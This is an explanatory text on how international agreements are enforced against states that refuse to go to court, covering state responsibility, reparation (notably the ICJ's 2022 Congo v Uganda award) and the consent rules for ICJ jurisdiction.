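# Enforcing international agreements against states that refuse adjudication

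## What does it mean that states are equal and have no superior?

International law is the body of rules that governs relations between states, including where their borders run, how they treat each other's diplomats, and which weapons they may test or keep. States make most of these rules by agreeing to them. No parliament legislates for all states, and no international court can judge a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. An agreement is therefore hard to enforce when one state breaks it and refuses to let anyone else decide the dispute, whereas a judge could decide a similar dispute between two companies. This difficulty is the same for agreements about rivers, nuclear arsenals or the most capable AI systems.

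Sovereign equality means that every state has the same legal standing and none has authority over another. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, makes this principle the basis of the organisation. White's *Countermeasures and Sanctions* describes the traditional picture, in which states are equal whatever their size or strength and take on obligations by consent, with no higher authority to impose them. So Nauru, a Pacific island of about twenty square kilometres, could bring Australia before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, over phosphate lands mined out before the island's independence. In 1992 the Court rejected Australia's objection that the claim had come too late.

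Lawyers express this principle in the maxim *par in parem non habet imperium*, "an equal has no authority over an equal." They usually trace it to Bartolus, a fourteenth-century Italian jurist writing about cities. Its main practical use today is state immunity, which generally bars one state's courts from judging another state's sovereign acts. A government with a grievance therefore cannot simply sue in its own courts.

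The Charter makes one large exception by letting the Security Council order every UN member to cut off economic relations with a state that threatens the peace. White sees this as a hierarchy that the older system lacked. But five of the Council's fifteen members hold permanent seats and a veto. The United States and China are among them, so either can block such an order against itself or a friendly state.

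A state without a superior still has duties. Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a state from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. Article 26 cannot be the ultimate source of the duty, because a treaty clause saying that treaties bind would have force only if treaties were already binding. Lawyers treat the rule as older than the Convention and independent of it. This matters in practice because the United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, and the State Department still regards many of its provisions as binding.

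### Who decides, and who acts

Suppose a company orders a hundred pumps, receives forty, and sues the supplier. A judge decides whether the supplier broke the contract and what it owes. If the supplier does not pay, court officers seize the money from its bank account. Establishing the breach, fixing the remedy, and carrying it out are three separate steps, and none of them requires the supplier's permission.

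If two states have a treaty dividing the water of a river, the downstream state may complain that its neighbour is holding water back, while the neighbour blames a drought. Unless both have accepted a court or an arbitrator, each government decides for itself whether the treaty was breached, and the two opinions have the same legal rank. *The Legitimacy of Economic Sanctions as Countermeasures for Wrongful Acts* (Damrosch, 2019) describes an international system that still lacks adequate institutions to determine violations, decide their consequences or impose sanctions.

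States can dispute the remedy as well as the breach. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, adopted articles on state responsibility that have become the standard account of what follows a breach. Under Article 43, an injured state, meaning one that was owed the obligation individually or is specially affected by the breach, may specify the conduct it wants stopped and the redress it wants. This demand does not bind the other state, and the two often bargain. Finland, for example, objected to Denmark's bridge across the Great Belt strait and eventually accepted compensation in a settlement.

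No higher authority exists to enforce the remedy. The injured state may put pressure on the other by its own means, within the limits of the law of countermeasures. The Commission, in its commentary on *Countermeasures*, treats such self-help as a feature of a decentralised system.

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt took all three decisions on their own. They accused Qatar of supporting terrorism, demanded among other things that it close the Al-Jazeera media network and end relations with Turkey and Iran, and imposed an embargo. White doubts that the embargo fits the strict definition of a countermeasure and cites it as a case of self-declared victims acting as "judge, jury, and executioner".

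A government that judges its own case may also be wrong, and then it becomes the wrongdoer. In the Commission's words, it "acts at its peril". In 2008 Greece objected to NATO membership for the country now named North Macedonia, although it had promised in a 1995 accord not to oppose such applications if certain conditions were met. Greece argued that its neighbour had broken the accord first. As White recounts, the International Court of Justice agreed in 2011 that the neighbour had breached the accord by using a disputed symbol, but it had stopped using the symbol in 2004. Greece's objection was therefore unlawful, because there was no longer a breach to respond to. The Court could rule on the dispute only because the accord gave it jurisdiction.

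States have an equal legal right to self-help, but using it harms some much more than others. A large economy can suspend a trade agreement with a small one at little harm to itself, while a small economy that suspends an agreement with a large one may ruin itself. The Commission concedes in its commentary on *Countermeasures* that self-help is open to abuse and that factual inequalities between states increase this danger.

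States can hand any of the three decisions to someone else and keep the rest. A treaty may let inspectors find facts but leave the response to governments. A court may rule on breach and remedy but have no means of enforcing the remedy. Most of the tools lawyers have devised against a state that refuses adjudication are meant either to transfer one of these decisions from the parties to someone else or to work without that transfer.

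### How a promise becomes binding

States take on obligations chiefly through treaties and custom. Dias (2024) defines custom as unwritten rules based on the generally accepted practice of states. States must also follow the practice in the belief that the law requires or permits it. The argument in *Third-party countermeasures* depends on this belief, because governments often impose sanctions without explaining which legal right they think they are using.

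Whether a document is a treaty does not depend on its name. Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a memorandum, a communiqué or an exchange of letters may qualify. The Convention covers only written agreements, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of oral ones.

The classic example of an oral undertaking is a conversation on 22 July 1919. Denmark wanted other governments to accept its sovereignty over the whole of Greenland, and its envoy had raised the matter with Nils Claus Ihlen, the Norwegian foreign minister. Ihlen answered that Norway would make no difficulties. On 10 July 1931, Norway proclaimed the occupation of part of eastern Greenland. Denmark took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of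 Justice.

The judges ruled on 5 April 1933, by twelve votes to two, that the occupation was unlawful and invalid. The judgment, available from WorldCourts, rests partly on Ihlen's answer, which obliged Norway not to contest Danish sovereignty, and all the more not to occupy any of the territory. The Court considered the answer binding because a foreign minister had given it on his government's behalf, to another government's envoy, on a subject within his responsibilities. Dionisio Anzilotti, one of the two dissenters, disagreed about what Denmark had asked for. He pointed to the similar assurances it had sought from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and Sweden, most of which he read as consent to a future extension of sovereignty. Yet he gave the exchange with Ihlen more weight than his colleagues did. He thought that if it amounted to a valid agreement, the Court should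 have looked there first for the rule that settled the dispute.

Sixty years later the question came up in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain over islands, shoals and their maritime boundary. Saudi Arabia was mediating, and in December 1990, at a summit in Doha, the three countries' foreign ministers signed minutes. These reaffirmed earlier commitments and allowed the dispute to go to the International Court of Justice if mediation had not succeeded by the following May. It had not, and Qatar applied to the Court in 1991. Bahrain's foreign minister, who thought the minutes were only a record of the meeting, protested that he had never meant to conclude a binding agreement and that under his country's constitution he could not have done so by signature alone.

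The Court held in 1994, based on the text and the circumstances, that the minutes were an international agreement. The ministers had listed commitments to which their governments consented, rather than only summarising a discussion. Bahrain's minister had signed such a text, so he could not say afterwards that he had intended only a political understanding.

The test is therefore objective. It depends on whether the words, in their setting, express an intention to create legal rights and duties. A minister's private state of mind counts for little, because otherwise any government could escape an agreement by testifying about what it had secretly meant. The drawback is that officials can commit their countries by careless drafting. So where foreign ministries want no legal obligation, they tend to write "will" instead of "shall" and "participants" instead of "parties", or add a sentence that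 disclaims legal effect.

The result is a political commitment, an undertaking between governments that they do not intend as law. Governments may take it very seriously, but a state that abandons it commits no internationally wrongful act (conduct attributable to a state that breaches one of its international obligations). It therefore owes no reparation and gives the others no right to take countermeasures. The United States government described the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments. When the United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran went to the International Court of Justice, but Damrosch explains that it relied on a 1955 treaty of amity between the two countries rather than on the nuclear deal.

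### To whom a state owes its obligation

Which states may complain of a breach depends on the kind of obligation. In the simplest case, one state owes a duty to one other, as under any treaty with two parties. A duty under a treaty with many parties can also be owed to one state in a particular case. Nearly every state has joined the convention that requires host states to protect embassies, but a host that fails to protect the Ruritanian embassy from a crowd breaches a duty it owes to Ruritania in particular.

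Other treaty obligations are owed to all the parties together, and lawyers call them obligations *erga omnes partes*. Any party may invoke a breach of these obligations, but normally only a specially affected party counts as injured. In the International Law Commission's example, if a state pollutes the high seas, the coastal states whose beaches are polluted are injured in a way that the other parties are not.

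Under a disarmament treaty, each party disarms on condition that the others do, so a serious breach by one radically changes the position of them all. The Commission therefore regards every other party as injured, even if none has suffered quantifiable damage. The same would hold if a party to the Antarctic Treaty claimed new territory in Antarctica. However, the Commission wanted to keep this category of breach narrow, and a minor infringement of a disarmament treaty would not fall within it.

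Finally, each state owes some obligations to all other states, whether or not a treaty imposes them. These are called obligations *erga omnes*. The International Court of Justice recognised them in 1970, and the Commission's commentary repeats the Court's examples, including the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination.

The terms for responses also need defining, because newspapers and diplomats use them loosely. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid or limiting diplomatic contacts. A countermeasure is a non-forcible act, such as suspending a trade agreement, that would be unlawful if it did not respond to the other state's earlier breach and aim to bring that state back into compliance. A sanction, in the usual legal sense, is a measure that a group of states takes together or that an international organisation orders,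 although Damrosch uses "economic sanctions" for any economic harm that one or more states or an institution inflicts on a target.

### Whether any of this is law

John Austin, an English legal philosopher, thought that international law was not really law. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he defined a law as the command of a sovereign whom people habitually obey, backed by a threat of punishment. States have no such sovereign above them, so he called the rules between them "positive morality", closer to a code of honour than to a statute.

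H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that threats do not create obligations. A gunman can force his victim to hand over money, but nobody would say that the victim had an obligation to pay. For Hart, obligation depends on people using a rule as a standard, claiming rights under it and criticising those who break it. Governments do this constantly. A government accused of breaking a treaty will usually dispute the facts or plead an exception, and will rarely argue that treaties do not bind.

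Hart granted that international law has no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction and no central system of sanctions, and he compared it to the law of a simple society. But he doubted that sanctions like those in domestic law would work between states. Individuals are roughly equal in strength, so the law-abiding majority can normally overpower an offender. Because states are unequal in strength, nobody can guarantee that those that follow the rules will be stronger than the state that breaks them. Hart therefore thought that organising punishment against a great power may carry terrible risks and add little to the deterrents that already exist.

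## What does a state owe when it breaks an agreement?

A state that breaks an agreement owes a debt to the states it wronged, much as a company that breaches a contract owes its customer. The law of state responsibility does not provide for punishment, and Hart doubted that states could safely organise it against a great power.

In July 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship belonging to Greenpeace, in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer on board. New Zealand convicted two of the agents and, under a 1986 agreement, handed them over to France, which promised to keep them for three years on Hao, a Pacific atoll with a French base. Major Alain Mafart left for Paris in December 1987 because he was ill. Captain Dominique Prieur left in May 1988, when she was pregnant and her father was dying. France sent neither of them back, and New Zealand took the dispute to arbitration.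 In 1990 the arbitrators held that the general law of state responsibility determines whether a state has an excuse for breaking a treaty and, if not, what it owes.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the law of state responsibility. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Neither bad intent nor damage is generally required, although a particular treaty may require one or the other. The articles are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them as customary international law.

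### Whose conduct counts

A state acts only through people. Under Article 4, it is responsible for the conduct of its organs, which include the ministries, the army, the courts and the legislature, as well as provinces and towns. A federal government therefore cannot escape responsibility by blaming a provincial governor. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when officials exceed their orders. In 1914 two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and had him shot when he did not pay. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their military position to commit these acts.

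Article 5 also makes a state responsible for bodies outside the government that its law empowers to exercise public authority. The Commission's examples include security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. The state is responsible only for what these bodies do in exercising that authority, which includes how a security firm treats prisoners but not whether it pays its office rent.

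Most companies exercise no public authority, so their conduct is not normally attributed to the state. If a chemical firm poisons a river that flows into the next country, its managers have not acted for their government, and the firm is not a party to any treaty on the river. The Commission treats even a state-owned corporation as separate from the state unless it exercises public authority or the government directs the conduct in question. The same rules would apply to a company that develops AI. Without this separation, every state would be responsible for everything its citizens do, but the separation also gives governments a reason to leave sensitive work to firms and militias.

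Article 8 is meant to close that gap by attributing private conduct to a state if the people involved acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The dispute is over how much control is enough.

During the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. The United States was still responsible for its own conduct, which included arming the rebels and laying mines in Nicaraguan waters.

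The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in 1999, in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It held that a state's "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, without proof that the state had directed each operation. Bosnia relied on this test when it sued Serbia over the massacre of more than 7,000 Muslim men at Srebrenica in July 1995. The International Court of Justice rejected the test in 2007 because it would make states responsible for too much conduct that was not their own. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army money and weapons, but Bosnia could not prove that Serbia had directed the massacre, so the court found that the genocide was not Serbia's act.

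The Court's reasoning is coherent, but it makes the injured state's case hard to prove. Evidence of effective control is found in orders, radio traffic and minutes of meetings, and the accused government holds most of these. It can support a militia for years without being held legally responsible for the militia's crimes unless someone finds the order.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct after the event if it adopts that conduct as its own. In November 1979 militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran. The Court found no proof that they had acted for Iran at the start, but the occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and announced that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former shah. Praise alone would not have made the occupation Iran's act.

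### The duty to take reasonable steps

Iran was in breach even before Khomeini spoke, because it had a duty to protect the embassy and its security forces had done nothing. Many obligations likewise make a state responsible for failing to take reasonable steps against harm by private actors, without proof that it controlled them. Lawyers call this the due diligence standard.

An early example is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines. The Court held in 1949 that Albania watched the strait too closely for anyone to have laid them without its knowledge, and that Albania should have warned the ships. A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The Court also allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence,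 because Albania controlled the place where direct evidence would have been.

In Pulp Mills, Argentina brought a case against Uruguay over a Finnish-owned mill on the river between them. The Court said in 2010 that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them with some vigilance on both public and private operators. The state must also ensure that an environmental impact assessment is done before any project that may cause significant harm across a border. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court applied a due diligence standard to greenhouse gas emissions as well.

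Due diligence is a duty of effort, so a state that tried reasonably hard and failed is not in breach. How much it must do depends on its means, its knowledge and its influence over the people concerned. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, because it did nothing despite knowing of the danger and having close ties to the Bosnian Serb leaders. But Bosnia received no money, because it could not show with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre.

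Under Article 14, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event happens. A neighbour that watches a government neglect a dangerous plant may therefore have no claim until the accident, unless the treaty also imposes duties that the government can breach earlier. In Pulp Mills, Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution but did prove that Uruguay had broken their treaty by authorising the works before informing the joint river commission. In an agreement about a dangerous technology, duties to notify, assess risks and admit inspectors may be more useful than a general promise to prevent harm.

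### Excuses

The articles recognise six excuses: consent, self-defence, lawful countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Force majeure requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes performance materially impossible, so a state cannot plead it just because a treaty has become expensive to perform. Distress covers someone who breaks a rule because there is no other reasonable way to save lives, such as a pilot who lands without permission at a foreign airfield in a storm. France pleaded distress for removing the agents from Hao. The arbitrators accepted the plea for Mafart's emergency evacuation, but not for France's failure to return him afterwards, and they rejected it altogether for Prieur.

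Necessity is the excuse most open to abuse, because a government that invokes it puts its own essential interests above its promise. Article 25 therefore allows it only if the breach is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed. A state that contributed to the situation cannot invoke necessity.

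Hungary pleaded necessity after abandoning its part of a Danube dam project, which it had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977. It feared for Budapest's drinking water and for wildlife along the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment can be an essential interest, but it found the dangers too uncertain and not imminent. Even a valid plea excuses a state only while the circumstances behind it last, and under Article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the state may still have to compensate others for material loss.

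### What follows from a breach

Under Article 29, a state that breaches an obligation must still perform it. Article 30 requires the state to stop a continuing breach and, if the circumstances call for it, to give assurances that it will not repeat the breach. The injured state often wants the breach stopped more than anything else, but the obligation can expire before a tribunal rules. New Zealand asked the arbitrators to order France to return the two agents to Hao. The agreed three years had run out by the time of the award, and the arbitrators held that France was no longer obliged to return them. They publicly declared that France had broken the agreement and recommended a fund to promote friendship between the two countries, with an initial two million dollars from France.

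The state must also repair the damage already done. The standard comes from a case about a nitrate factory at Chorzów in Upper Silesia, which Poland took over from its German owners in 1922 in breach of a convention with Germany. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that the wrongdoer must, "as far as possible", undo the effects of its breach and restore the situation that would probably have existed without it. The two governments settled before the court had valued the factory.

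A state that breaks an agreement first owes restitution, which means restoring the earlier situation, for instance by returning property or withdrawing an unlawful arrest warrant. It need not do so if restitution is materially impossible or if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. Argentina asked the Court to order Uruguay to dismantle the pulp mill, but the Court refused because Uruguay had broken only procedural duties. If restitution does not repair all the damage, the state owes compensation for any remaining damage that can be assessed in money, including proven loss of profit. If neither remedy can repair an injury, such as an affront to the injured state, the state owes satisfaction, which may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or an apology. A court's declaration that the state broke the law is often sufficient satisfaction.

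Reparation may not be punitive, as the International Court of Justice repeated in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022). The injured state must also show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and the damage. In that case, this requirement accounts for much of the difference between what the Democratic Republic of the Congo claimed and what the Court awarded.

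### What Uganda owed Congo

Between August 1998 and June 2003, Ugandan troops fought unlawfully in eastern Congo, occupied the district of Ituri and supported rebel groups elsewhere. The Court found Uganda responsible in 2005 and left the two governments to negotiate how much it owed. They failed to agree, and Congo went back to the Court in 2015. In February 2022 the Court set the following sums.

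| Damage | Congo's claim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| To persons | $4.35 billion | $225 million |
| To property | $240 million | $40 million |
| To natural resources | $1.04 billion | $60 million |
| To the economy as a whole | $5.71 billion | nothing |
| Total | $11.35 billion | $325 million |

Congo thus received less than three per cent of its claim. It had also asked for $125 million as satisfaction, which the judges refused.

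Deaths were the largest item in Congo's claim for harm to persons. Congo started from an estimate by the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, of 3.9 million deaths above the normal rate. It rounded this up to four million, divided by ten out of caution, and multiplied by 0.45, which was meant to reflect Uganda's share of responsibility. The result was 180,000 civilian deaths. Congo valued 40,000 of these, which it counted as deliberate killings, at $34,000 each, and the rest, together with the deaths of 2,000 soldiers, at $18,913 each, for a total of $4.05 billion.

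The judges rejected almost every step. Surveys of excess deaths count all deaths above the usual number, whatever the cause, so they cannot show which ones Uganda caused. The judges also found no basis in law or fact for the 45 per cent. Congo had also submitted forms recording 5,440 deaths, but most did not include the dead person's name, and many listed someone other than Uganda as responsible.

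A database at Uppsala University was more useful. It listed 14,663 civilians who died as a direct result of the conflict, 5,769 of them in Ituri, but linked only 32 deaths to clashes involving Ugandan troops. If Congo had needed to prove that Ugandan soldiers killed the civilians, it might have recovered almost nothing. But an occupying power has a duty of vigilance over everyone in the territory, including rebels, so the judges reversed the burden of proof for Ituri. Uganda had to show that a given death did not result from its neglect, and it offered no such evidence. It argued, relying on the Srebrenica judgment, that the deaths would have happened anyway, but the judges thought that case was too different from one about occupation.

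Outside Ituri, where several armies and rebel groups were fighting, Congo kept the burden of proof. The judges also thought the database missed many deaths everywhere. After comparing the database with UN reports, they concluded that Uganda owed reparation for 10,000 to 15,000 deaths.

The judges awarded one global sum of $225 million for all damage to persons, rather than a set amount for each of the estimated 10,000 to 15,000 deaths. The sum also covers injuries, sexual violence, child soldiers and the displacement of perhaps 100,000 to 500,000 people in Ituri alone. If it were all for the deaths, it would come to between $15,000 and $22,500 for each, so the real figure must be lower. The judges explained that courts dealing with mass claims accept weaker proof and reduce the sums to allow for the uncertainty. This spared Congo the impossible task of naming every victim, but nobody can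 reconstruct how the judges got from the evidence to $225 million. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* lists evidence among the matters on which the judgment raised new questions.

Congo won nothing for the damage to its economy as a whole. Two experts from Kinshasa had used a model by the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler to estimate the war's cost at $12.7 billion, and Congo claimed 45 per cent of that from Uganda. Uganda then hired Collier and Hoeffler, who criticised how the experts had used their model. The judges found no sufficient causal link between Uganda's unlawful acts and the economic damage, and left open whether a state can ever recover such losses.

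Uganda had to pay five instalments of $65 million, one each September from 2022 to 2026, with six per cent interest on late payments. Its foreign ministry rejected the judgment and any finding of wrongdoing by its army, according to TRT World's *Uganda calls ICJ ruling awarding DR Congo reparations 'unfair and wrong'*. Congo had nonetheless received four instalments, or $260 million, by June 2026, according to *Congo’s $260 Million Uganda Reparations Vanish Into Corruption* (2026) from the Rwandan news outlet KT Press. Congo's justice ministry gave the same total in September, according to allAfrica's *Une première phase de réparations de 120 millions USD lancée* (2026). The last instalment was due on 1 September, so Uganda may have been late, or the ministry may not have counted the payment yet.

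Little of the money has reached individual victims. The Congolese fund that distributes it lists 14,800 people in Kisangani as having received $2,000 each, a total of about $30 million, and auditors are still checking the list, according to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement alloue 30 millions USD à chacune des quatre provinces concernées* (2026). Prosecutors have accused a former justice minister, Constant Mutamba, of directing about $20 million in fraudulent payments from the fund, which he denies, according to Africanews's *Prosecutors seek 15-year prison sentence for ex-justice minister* (2026). Uganda owes its debt to the Congolese state, so its payments discharge that debt whatever the Congolese government does with the money.

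### A debt without a judgment

Uganda's duty to repair the damage began with its wrongful acts, before the judgments of 2005 and 2022. A court only finds that such a duty exists and determines how much is owed. The Commission's commentary to Article 1 in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* states that the new legal relations arise from the wrongful act itself. The treaty need not mention reparation. The textbook chapter *State responsibility* explains that any breach triggers the general rules, although a treaty's own system of remedies usually prevails where the two conflict.

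When the other state denies the breach, however, whether it owes anything is one government's opinion against another's. Congo waited more than twenty years for its first payment from Uganda, even though the Court had jurisdiction over Uganda. Its parallel case against Rwanda failed in 2006 because Rwanda had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

An obligation to make reparation has some value even when it has not been proven, because it is the legal basis for countermeasures and gives the two sides something to bargain over. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake, China did not believe this, and neither went to court. By the end of the year the United States had paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured, which it described as voluntary, and had agreed to pay $28 million for the building.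 China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage by demonstrators to American diplomatic buildings in China. The two governments settled on these sums without agreeing on what had happened. Both also wanted to repair the relationship, and without that wish neither would have had a legal way to collect.

### Harm that money cannot repair

The Chorzów formula requires reparation only "as far as possible", and the worst harms can barely be repaired. The Court acknowledged this in the Danube case, where it called for vigilance and prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation for it has inherent limits.

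Even when harm can be valued in money, the responsible state may be unable to pay. Uganda argued that compensation must not exceed a state's financial capacity, and the International Court of Justice avoided the question by finding that Uganda could afford $325 million. Iraq paid about $52 billion for its invasion of Kuwait, but only because the Security Council took a share of its oil revenue for decades. The planned claims commission for Ukraine will also need a source of money.

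A limit on what a state can pay also weakens deterrence. Suppose breaking an agreement would earn a government $10 billion and carry a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 trillion of harm abroad. The expected harm is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But if the government can pay at most $50 billion, it expects to pay only $5 billion, so the breach is still profitable. This is true even if a court always finds the breach and awards full compensation. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation for private wrongdoers in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem.

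An injured state may also choose not to bring a claim, or a large enough catastrophe may leave no state to bring one. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, fallout led to restrictions on sheep farming as far away as Wales. No government brought a claim against the Soviet Union, perhaps because several affected states ran reactors of their own and did not want to set a precedent.

Compensation is therefore a poor safeguard for agreements meant to prevent such a catastrophe. If one party secretly builds forbidden weapons, the others are injured but may have no financial loss for it to compensate. They can still demand, without proving damage, that it stop, dismantle what it has built and give assurances for the future. But they have to discover the breach while it can still be undone.

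## When can a state be taken to court, and what if it refuses?

The International Court of Justice could rule on Congo's claim against Uganda but not on its claim against Rwanda, because only Uganda had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Every UN member is a party to the Court's Statute, the treaty that sets out its powers, but the Court still needs a state's consent to judge it. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) lists four ways for a state to consent: an agreement to submit one dispute, a clause in a treaty, a general declaration made in advance, and acceptance after another state has filed a case. If the two governments disagree about whether a state has consented, the Court decides.

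### Consent to a single dispute

Two states can refer a dispute to the Court by special agreement. Gabon and Equatorial Guinea both claimed three uninhabited islands in Corisco Bay, and they asked the Court which legal texts had force between them. In May 2025 the Court held that the "Bata Convention" Gabon relied on was not a binding treaty, according to the Centre for International Law's *ICT Bulletin Issue 01* (2025). In cases like this, both governments want an answer, and they may also want to be able to blame a court when they defend a concession at home.

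A state can also consent after another has sued it, which lawyers call *forum prorogatum*. In 2006 Djibouti sued France at the International Court of Justice for withholding a judicial file about the death of a French judge, and France agreed to let the Court decide. Such consent is rare. Under rules adopted in 1978, the Court no longer lists a suit that depends on it as a case unless the respondent consents. In 2014 the Marshall Islands filed against nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Six of them, including the United States, Russia and China, had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction and did not consent to these suits, so those applications never became cases.

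### Consent through a treaty

Few disputes reach the Court with the current agreement of both sides. *Compromissory Clauses and the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* explains that a state suing an unwilling opponent must rely on consent the opponent gave earlier. This consent is often in a compromissory clause, which sends disputes about a treaty to a court or tribunal. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, examine why treaties have become more important than general declarations in bringing cases to the Court.

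A typical clause, Article 22 of the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, lets any party to a dispute go to the Court if negotiation and the convention's own procedures have not settled the matter. Georgia sued Russia under this clause in August 2008, during their war. In 2011 the Court dismissed the case because Georgia had not first tried to negotiate with Russia about racial discrimination.

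A compromissory clause also covers only disputes about its own treaty. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, no treaty allowed Ukraine to bring the invasion itself before the Court. Ukraine instead sued under the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had used a false accusation of genocide as a pretext. In 2024 the Court held that the convention did not govern the legality of the invasion. It agreed to consider only Ukraine's request for a ruling that Ukraine had not committed genocide.

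Many treaties let a state join but reject the compromissory clause, which allows disputes to be taken to court. The United States accepted the Genocide Convention on condition that nobody could sue it at the International Court of Justice without its specific consent in each case. That reservation ended Yugoslavia's suit against the United States over the 1999 NATO bombing within weeks. Rwanda had also made a reservation to this clause, and the Court upheld it in 2006. The judges accepted that no state may depart from the ban on genocide, but held that this did not give them jurisdiction. In May 2025 the Court removed Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates from its list because the Emirates had made a similar reservation.

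Governments can also withdraw consent they gave by treaty. In 2005 the United States left the protocol that let other states sue it over the treatment of their arrested citizens, a year after Mexico won a case under it. In 2018 it announced that it would end the 1955 treaty of amity that Iran was using to sue it. A pending case continues after such a withdrawal, but a state that wants to sue later has to find another treaty that allows it.

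### The optional clause

Article 36(2) of the Statute, known as the optional clause, lets a state declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. The disputes may concern a treaty, any other question of international law, the facts of an alleged breach or the reparation for it. Iceland made such a declaration on 26 February 2026. This brought the total to 75, according to the American Society of International Law's bulletin *International Law in Brief*, which relies on the Court's announcement.

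That is about 39 per cent of UN members, and most of these states have attached reservations. Of the 74 declarations Penny counted before Iceland's, 58 contained at least one substantive reservation. States commonly exclude disputes they have agreed to settle in another way, disputes older than a certain date, and matters within their domestic jurisdiction. Several Commonwealth members exclude disputes with one another, which is why Pakistan could not sue India in 1999 after India shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft.

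An opposing state can also invoke a reservation against the state that made it. France had excluded from the Court's jurisdiction any matter that France itself considered domestic. When France sued Norway over unpaid bonds, Norway relied on this exclusion, although Norway's own declaration contained nothing similar. The Court dismissed the case in 1957.

On 10 May 1994, Canada made a reservation excluding disputes over its fishing controls in the north-west Atlantic from the Court's jurisdiction. Two days later, a law took effect that allowed it to enforce those controls beyond its own waters. The following March, Canadian officials seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas. Spain sued, and the Court held in 1998 that the reservation left it without jurisdiction. The judges observed that states sometimes make reservations "precisely because they feel vulnerable about the legality of their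 position or policy".

Iran surprised Canada in June 2023 by making a narrow declaration on state immunity and suing the next day. Two months later, Canada changed its own declaration. Any state must now give Canada at least six months' written notice before suing, but Canada can amend or end its declaration at any moment, so it can use the notice period to exclude the dispute. Penny concludes that Canada now controls whether anyone can sue it under the optional clause, and points to earlier declarations by Britain and Latvia with the same problem. Germany also adopted a more restrictive declaration in October 2025. *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt, 2026) describes it as a response to the case Nicaragua had brought over Gaza.

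The optional clause works best for disputes that nobody expected, because a government that plans to break an agreement can usually exclude the subject from the court's jurisdiction first.

### The five permanent members

The permanent members of the Security Council have accepted very little of this jurisdiction. The table compares their positions on the optional clause with those on the Genocide Convention's compromissory clause.

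| State | Optional clause | Genocide Convention clause |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Declaration in force, with wide reservations | Accepts |
| France | Withdrew in 1974 | Accepts |
| United States | Gave notice of withdrawal in 1985 | Requires its specific consent in each case |
| China | No declaration; in 1972 Beijing disowned the previous government's | Rejects |
| Russia | Never made a declaration | Has accepted since 1989 |

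Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, did not appear, and later withdrew its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful. French ministers had publicly announced that atmospheric testing would end, and in December 1974 the judges held that these statements bound France and left nothing to decide.

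The United States tried to withdraw more quickly. On 6 April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued it over the contras and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours, it announced that its 1946 declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. But in that declaration the United States had promised to give six months' notice of termination. The Court held it to that promise and accepted the case. In October 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending the declaration altogether.

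An older American reservation still excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every treaty party the decision would affect was before the Court. The judges therefore could not apply the UN Charter's ban on force to Nicaragua's claim. They instead relied on customary law, which they found to contain much the same ban.

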